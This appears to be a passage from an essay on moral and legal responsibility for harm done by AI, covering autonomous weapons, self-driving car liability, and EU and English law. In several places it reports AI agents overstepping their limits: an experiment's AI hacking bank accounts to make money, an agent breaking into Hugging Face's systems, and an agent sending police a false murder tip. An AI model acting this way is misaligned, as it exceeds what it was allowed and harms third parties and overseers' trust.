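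The gap in blame is smaller than Sparrow suggests. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes bombs surrendering soldiers, and uses it where soldiers are likely to surrender, is at fault for using it. The gap remains only if the decisions to build the weapon and to use it were both reasonable.

### Living with a gap in blame

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports Daniel Tigard's argument that if a machine is not a fitting subject of blame, and nobody can trace responsibility to a human, then the demand to hold someone responsible is ill-founded. People accept this about the careful driver, but it is harder to accept about the soldiers, because the attack looks like murder even though there is no murderer. Sparrow also makes the practical point that the laws of war depend on having someone to prosecute. If an army could commit atrocities by machine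 without any risk of a trial, its officers would have less reason to prevent them.

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that even a real gap need not be a disaster. Engineers can often stop a machine from repeating a mistake without punishing anyone, and a funeral can affirm the worth of a dead soldier. The point about prevention is good where engineers can find the fault. But the funeral is a poor answer to Sparrow, because the dead soldier's own side usually holds it, and Sparrow is concerned with the respect an army owes to the enemies it kills.

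Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. Following a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, he distinguishes gaps in blame, in public accountability and in compensation. His argument starts from choices in which every option leaves some obligation unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Doctors who make such choices have to live with them. Delegating the choice to a machine could ease some of that burden, but only if people accept that no one is responsible in the usual way for the decision. Danaher claims only that such a gap is sometimes worth having.

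His argument does not help with the surrendering soldiers, because whether to bomb them is not a dilemma. Even in the case of the two patients, the hospital is responsible under Honoré's premises for handing over the decision and for what follows. The doctor might rightly stop feeling guilty, but somebody should still speak to the family.

### A machine's choice as a later intervention

The argument so far assumes that the bombing is part of what the officer did. But Honoré says later interventions limit which consequences belong to an agent, and the weapon's choice came after the officer's order. In *Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré imagine someone who throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken beside a forest. They say he has caused the forest fire if a light breeze fans the flames, but if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger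 has caused it. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds experimental support for Hart and Honoré's two main principles, which concern human choices and abnormal events.

The question is whether the weapon is more like the breeze or the stranger. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls AI systems non-voluntary actors because they cannot choose not to act as they do. If that is right, a machine's selection of a target is not a free choice, and the bombing remains the officer's doing. Sparrow's imaginary weapon, which acts on its own beliefs and values, seems closer to the stranger.

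The stranger's act ends the smoker's responsibility because it is free and informed, and anyone who can act that way can usually answer for what they do. A weapon with that ability would therefore be responsible itself, and a weapon without it would leave the officer responsible. Sparrow needs a weapon that is free enough to end the officer's responsibility but not free enough to be responsible itself. His own comparison with child soldiers suggests that such cases are rare. Lauwaert and Oimann observe that if an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, people will probably hold the officer responsible. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon also sends it to choose targets, much as the cricket club invited batsmen to hit balls, so he can hardly treat it as a stranger.

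Hart and Honoré took their principles from ordinary thinking, so it matters how ordinary people judge machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about a user who asks an AI system to make money and a system that decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated the AI's causal contribution at 80 out of 100 on average and the user's at 42. In a second experiment, some participants read that the user had ordered the hacking, and they gave the user 82 and the AI 62. When the AI chose both the goal and the means, participants still gave the user 48.

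People therefore seem to give some weight to a machine's choice without disregarding the user's contribution. They also distinguish machines from people. When the researchers swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and a person doing the hacking, participants consistently rated the person as the greater cause. These findings don't prove that the user is responsible, but they fit Honoré's account better than a complete break in causation would.

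Lawyers have considered the same possibility. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, reports a suggestion that a learning system may behave so unpredictably that courts could treat it as a superseding cause, a later event that frees a careless person from liability. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024) points out that if AI can count as an intervening agent, people could avoid liability by using it. An army would then have a reason to buy the most autonomous weapon available. This is a policy objection, but Honoré could take it into account because he thought that how far back to trace a cause depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

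Even if the weapon's choice did break the causal chain, the army could be responsible for its weapons much as an employer is for employees. Honoré notes in *Causation in the Law*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people can also bear the risk of harm done by a thing or an animal, such as a dangerous dog. But the army would bear that risk only if it accepted it or a rule imposed it.

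### The school in Minab

Sparrow noticed that a version of his problem remains when a human makes the final decision but relies on an AI for information. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks objects as friend or foe. A real case may be the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

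AI's role in the strike is disputed. US forces were using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026.

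If officers ignored warnings, they were at fault and there is no gap in blame. Amodei's point about the final decision matters for the companies, because a human choice made after a machine's output would end the makers' responsibility only if it was both free and informed. An officer who believes that a school is a military target has not chosen to bomb a school, so his decision would not by itself clear whoever supplied the false information.

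The state that carried out the strike is responsible in Honoré's sense, whatever investigators conclude about the software. His examples of unintended consequences of a state's action or failure to act include the deaths in the Irish famine and in the concentration camps of the Boer War. He says that accepting responsibility for such consequences can be necessary for a nation's self-respect and for reconciliation with the victims.

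### Harm of a kind nobody foresaw

The gap may reopen if Perry is right that people are responsible only for outcomes they could have foreseen and avoided. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* describes the concern that courts will be unable to trace harm done by unpredictable, self-modifying machines to any human wrong. Lauwaert and Oimann also concede that a gap may exist where nobody could foresee the consequences.

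Much depends on how precisely one has to foresee such harms. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a care home with robots that adapt to residents' preferences and help them stand. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders and wrists. No one could have foreseen that sequence, but anyone who uses a robot to lift frail people can foresee that it might pull too hard, just as anyone who launches a weapon can foresee that it might kill the wrong people. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's errors because it does not guarantee against them, but drivers have no better knowledge of the accidents they may cause.

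This answer works best for machines with a narrow purpose. A harm becomes less foreseeable as its description becomes more detailed, so the answer depends on choosing a sensible level of detail. The purpose of a weapon or a lifting robot suggests one. An AI system that can do almost anything on a computer does not, and a user who asks it to make money may foresee little more than that something could go wrong. Carro and Lagnado's first group of participants rated the user's ability to foresee the outcome at only 38 out of 100. On Perry's test such a user might not be responsible, though the developer, who should know more about how the system behaves, still could be.

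Honoré could avoid this gap by not making foreseeability a condition. But then the woman in the vintage dress would again be responsible for the crash at the traffic lights. It seems better to accept the condition, even though it leaves an occasional gap when a machine does harm of a kind nobody could reasonably have expected.

Porter's own solution is closer to Honoré's lecture. She argues that people who delegate a task to an autonomous system are responsible for the harm it does, even if they have lost control of it and did not foresee what it would do. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if they ignored moral values when assessing the risk, or if the purpose did not justify the risk.

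Few writers use Honoré by name to argue against the responsibility gap. Porter takes from Scanlon the distinction between attributing a harm to someone and blaming them for it, and Lauwaert and Oimann do not mention Honoré. Work on AI that does cite him tends to draw on his book with Hart, as Carro and Lagnado do. In *When Machines Break The Law*, Morales (2025) uses Hart and Honoré's distinctions about causation to argue that AI systems should themselves be legal persons and criminally liable. Honoré writes in his encyclopedia entry that modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as corporations and states responsible.

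Porter would hold responsible both the person who uses a system and the people who designed and approved it. Several people may then have to answer for one injury. Some philosophers think the real difficulty with AI is that too many people are responsible.

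## The self-driving car: who should pay when many people contributed?

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (published online in 2024) that harm done by AI usually leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. In one of his examples, Carol, an engineer, designs a self-driving car's software to speed up whenever the sensors detect a clear road. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads, because he trusts the car to cope with bad weather. One foggy day the sensors detect a gap, the car speeds up, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

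Suppose the crash injures a cyclist even though Carol and Dan both took reasonable care. A court might well question whether they did, since Carol's tests missed the fog and Dan bought tyres that slip in the wet. But if either was careless, the ordinary law of negligence can deal with the case.

### Too many people to answer

Kiener is concerned with answerability, which means being open to a justified demand to explain one's conduct. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" because it does not require fault. Williams's blameless lorry driver meets both conditions, and so do Carol and Dan.

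Answering may not take long. The lorry driver might only have to say that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. The child's parents have a right to hear this from him even if they already know it. Strict answerability is therefore a much lighter burden than strict liability, because someone can avoid blame and any duty to pay by showing that she took due care.

Kiener's argument starts from Gardner's idea that when someone fails to satisfy a reason, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. After a fatal accident, the next best thing includes facing the victim's family. A driver who dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would show them disrespect, and so harm them again. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes,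 not as a proof.

The article takes the idea that answerability can be strict from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. It does not cite Honoré, although its account agrees with his about the careful driver. Kiener develops the article's account in a book, *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), which also proposes that philosophers can learn about moral responsibility by studying legal responsibility. Honoré did much the same when he took the principle of benefit and burden from the law of sales.

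Kiener's account differs from Honoré's mainly by requiring an obligation to guard against harm. For Honoré, intervening in the world is enough. Kiener's condition excuses the woman in the vintage dress, who had no obligation to guard against a stranger mistaking her for his lost love. It also helps with machines that behave unexpectedly, because the obligation concerns a type of harm. Carol did not foresee this particular gap in the fog, but anyone who writes software for cars has to guard against crashes. This seems a better limit on outcome responsibility than how precisely someone could have foreseen an accident, at least where a person's role makes her obligations clear.

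Kiener also considers a case where Carol's software and Dan's settings would each have caused the crash alone. Both are then fully answerable, because a second cause excuses neither of them. In another case, Dan's settings cause the crash, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused it a moment later. Only Dan is answerable, and Carol escapes by luck, like a careless driver who happens not to hit anyone.

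A real car would involve many more people. Kiener lists testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives, all with some obligation to guard against crashes. Making only a small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, but does not remove it. Yet holding everyone answerable is unworkable, and picking out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that somebody could volunteer to answer, and others could then hold that person answerable without injustice. But a company that faces a large claim has little reason to volunteer.

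The dilemma is less severe on Kiener's own account, because people can first approach whoever has the strongest duty to answer, and that order is not arbitrary. The dilemma is weaker still for compensation. Carol's explanation cannot replace Dan's, because they made different decisions, but the cyclist's losses need to be covered only once, and a single payer can do that. The law can require one person to pay her, provided there is a good reason for choosing that person, and let the payer recover shares from the others later.

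### Why the manufacturer?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this from "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

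Software is a product under the Directive, and a company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The cyclist would therefore claim against the company that made the car, not against its employee Carol. She would have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a car that speeds up in fog probably does. The court assesses the car and not its makers' conduct, so careful testing is no defence. The cyclist does not have to explain how the AI works, and if technical complexity makes proof too difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, although the company can try to rebut the presumption.

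Dan's tyres do not reduce what the company owes her, because a court may not lower a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party contributed. If the maker of a faulty sensor were also liable, she could claim the whole sum from either company, and the one that paid could seek a share from the other. As a private owner, Dan owes nothing under the Directive, though other national laws may make him liable.

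The Directive also addresses Matthias's worry about learning machines. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the rules, the European Union states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. On that principle, the maker of the toy dog would normally pay for the harm caused by its gallop.

A manufacturer, however, owes nothing if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The cyclist then bears the loss, unless her country has kept or introduced a rule that removes this defence. The defence fits Perry's view, which limits responsibility to what people could have foreseen and avoided. It is harder to reconcile with Honoré's idea of betting, since a company that sells a new kind of car is betting, among other things, that the car has no flaws that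 nobody can yet detect.

Honoré's premises explain the choice of the manufacturer fairly well. In his lecture, he holds sellers responsible for what they inflict on the public, even if someone else made it. The recitals also defend liability without fault in terms close to his, as a "fair apportionment of risk inherent in modern technological production". The principle of benefit and burden supports making the company pay, because it profits from every car, but it also supports making Dan pay, because he has the use of one.

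One reason to make the company pay rather than Dan is that it made the larger bet, though Honoré did not make this argument. Dan chose one set of tyres, while the company put the same software into every car it sold. As in Keating's argument for charging the activity, the crash is bad luck for Dan but closer to a regular cost for the company, which can include it in the price. The objection that a strict rule could ruin the payer is therefore much weaker for a large carmaker.

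Special risk gives less support for strict liability. Pinchas Huberman, in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, argues that self-driving cars will probably be safer than human drivers, so courts should not treat them like wild animals or explosives, for which they traditionally impose strict liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, takes the opposite view of advanced AI, arguing that nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. Porcaro wrote after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

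Both views could be right, because they concern different machines. A self-driving car does something dangerous that people already do, and may do it more safely, whereas an agent that breaks into other companies' computers adds a new danger. Under the condition inferred from Honoré in the cricket case, special risk would justify strict liability for such an agent but not for every machine that uses AI.

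### The insurer and the deployer

Under British law, the car's insurer would pay the cyclist instead. Part 1 of the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force in Great Britain since April 2021, covers vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The legal scholar James Goudkamp explains that it makes the insurer strictly liable for damage the car causes while driving itself, and then lets the insurer bring claims against others.

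The insurer did not write the software or fit the tyres, so its own conduct does not make it responsible for the crash. Like Honoré's lender who vouched for a car, it has taken on responsibility, but in return for a premium. Making insurers pay is not arbitrary, because they have the money and are easy to find, but it has little to do with who brought about the crash.

Huberman would make the deployer, the person or company that puts the machine to use, pay. The deployer would be vicariously liable for the machine's wrongs in the course of its deployment, however careful the deployer had been. Because vicarious liability depends on somebody else's wrong, Huberman proposes that the law treat autonomous machines as agents that can commit wrongs, but not as legal persons who could owe money.

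In the cyclist's case, a court would presumably ask whether the car drove badly. A human driver who sped up at a brief gap in the fog would probably be careless, so the deployer would pay. This result is attractive if the car belongs to a taxi company. But if Dan is the deployer, he has to pay for a flaw he couldn't see or fix, and the bill could ruin him if he has no insurance.

Huberman describes tort law as concerned with "a version of outcome-responsibility", but this version requires losses to be traced to wrongful actions, a condition Honoré does not impose. The difference matters when a car drives perfectly and still hits someone. On Huberman's account, the deployer would owe nothing because the car did nothing wrong. The manufacturer would probably owe nothing under the European Directive either, because a car that drives perfectly is unlikely to be defective. Only the British rule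 for insurers seems to cover this case.

English law does not currently accept Huberman's proposal. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published the legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that AI has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does.

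In a few settings, English law comes close to Huberman's result on different grounds. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, give the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because it cannot delegate its duty to protect patients. It can only ask the developer for a contribution afterwards. Private car owners do not generally owe cyclists a duty of this kind.

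### If nobody was careless

The taskforce expects negligence to be the main basis for claims where no contract applies. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the developer of a narrow application is more likely to owe a duty of care than the developer of a general-purpose model, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that a particular one may be hard to foresee. Driving software is a narrow application, so Carol's company probably owes the cyclist a duty. But the duty requires only reasonable care, so if the company and Dan both took it, the cyclist gets nothing from either of them in negligence.

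According to the Law Gazette, one of the speakers on the statement said that a consultation had raised questions about "liability gaps", including harm that results from a reasonable decision to use AI. On Honoré's account, Carol's company and Dan are both responsible here, because both can acknowledge the crash as their doing. The only gap is in compensation, like the one that left Bessie Stone without a legal right to damages.

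A strict liability rule already closes part of the gap in England. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer can be liable without fault if AI in a physical product, such as a car, injures someone. The Act generally does not cover standalone software, so someone harmed by a medical app would usually have to prove negligence, while the cyclist would not. It is hard to see why a victim's rights should depend on whether the software came inside a machine. The Law Commission is reviewing the rule.

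Fault-based rules also have advantages. Developers know that taking care will protect them from liability, and possible victims have more reason to be careful because they can't count on payment. A strict rule can keep some of that second advantage if courts consider the victim's carelessness. For example, the European Directive lets courts reduce the payment if the cyclist was riding without lights. If she was careful, they will ignore her part in the accident, even though the injury would not have happened without her.

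The effect on innovation is a more serious concern. If compensation were owed for every accident a self-driving car had, while human drivers paid only for careless ones, the safer kind of car could have higher liability costs. Some buyers would then go on driving themselves, and more people might die. This objection is much stronger against a rule that covers even perfect driving than against one that requires a defect. The European legislators exempted free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity so as not to hamper research. They also expect clearer liability rules to encourage people to use AI, which may be right, though the recital gives no evidence for it.

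Negligence can also give developers a reason not to issue safety updates. The taskforce thinks an application developer who has issued them may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care, but A&O Shearman expect the danger of not updating to outweigh any temptation to do nothing. The European Directive is clearer on this point, because a manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defect by saying that it arose after the sale if the cause was a missing safety update within its control.

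Proving fault is especially hard when nobody can say why a machine did what it did. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make this easier for victims. It would have let courts presume a causal link and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Parliament had gone further in 2020, calling for strict liability for the operators of such systems. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement.

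*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a renewed debate in October 2026, in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The charger comparison fits defective AI, which the new product liability rules already cover in many cases. But the safety rules Kokalari cited do not entitle the cyclist to compensation for her injuries if the company has followed them.

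### Paying to prevent the next crash

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil defends strict liability mainly as a way to make AI developers take account of the risks they create. Like much of the current support for strict liability, his argument has little to do with who is responsible for past harm. He has also proposed punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Honoré's account could not justify the extra payment, because nobody is responsible for a disaster that has not happened.

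Politicians also argue from deterrence. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would make AI safer than new rules would. But American law has not settled whether developers or users should pay, since both shape what a model does.

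For Weil, the best person to pay is whoever can do most to prevent the next accident. That could be Carol's company, which can correct the software in every car, but making owners pay as well might lead them to choose better tyres. Weil's argument also depends on whether liability changes what people do. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source development. If companies tested their cars no more carefully under a strict rule, the argument from deterrence would mostly fail. Honoré's argument would be unaffected, because it concerns who should bear a loss that has already happened.

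### Companies and their own histories

Honoré's argument from fairness extends easily to businesses, since a company that profits from its cars can hardly disclaim responsibility for their crashes. His argument from identity is harder to apply. Havel had a sense of himself to recover, but a company cannot feel regret, and its identity depends on the law, so it remains the same company even if it denies all responsibility.

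The argument from identity applies much better to Carol than to the company. She may need to accept that her software injured someone, even though she did nothing wrong. She could explain her decisions to the cyclist and say she is sorry, while the company pays. One could reply that companies also have characters and histories, so a carmaker that asks the public to judge it by its millions of safe miles should also count its crashes. This reply repeats the argument from fairness.

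Still, a company can acknowledge what it has done only if it knows about it. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Kahn describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments concerned only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in its logs. Records serve some of the same purposes for a company as memory does for a person, and the European Directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep them. If the law requires a car to log what it does and Dan's car cannot, the court will presume that the car was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
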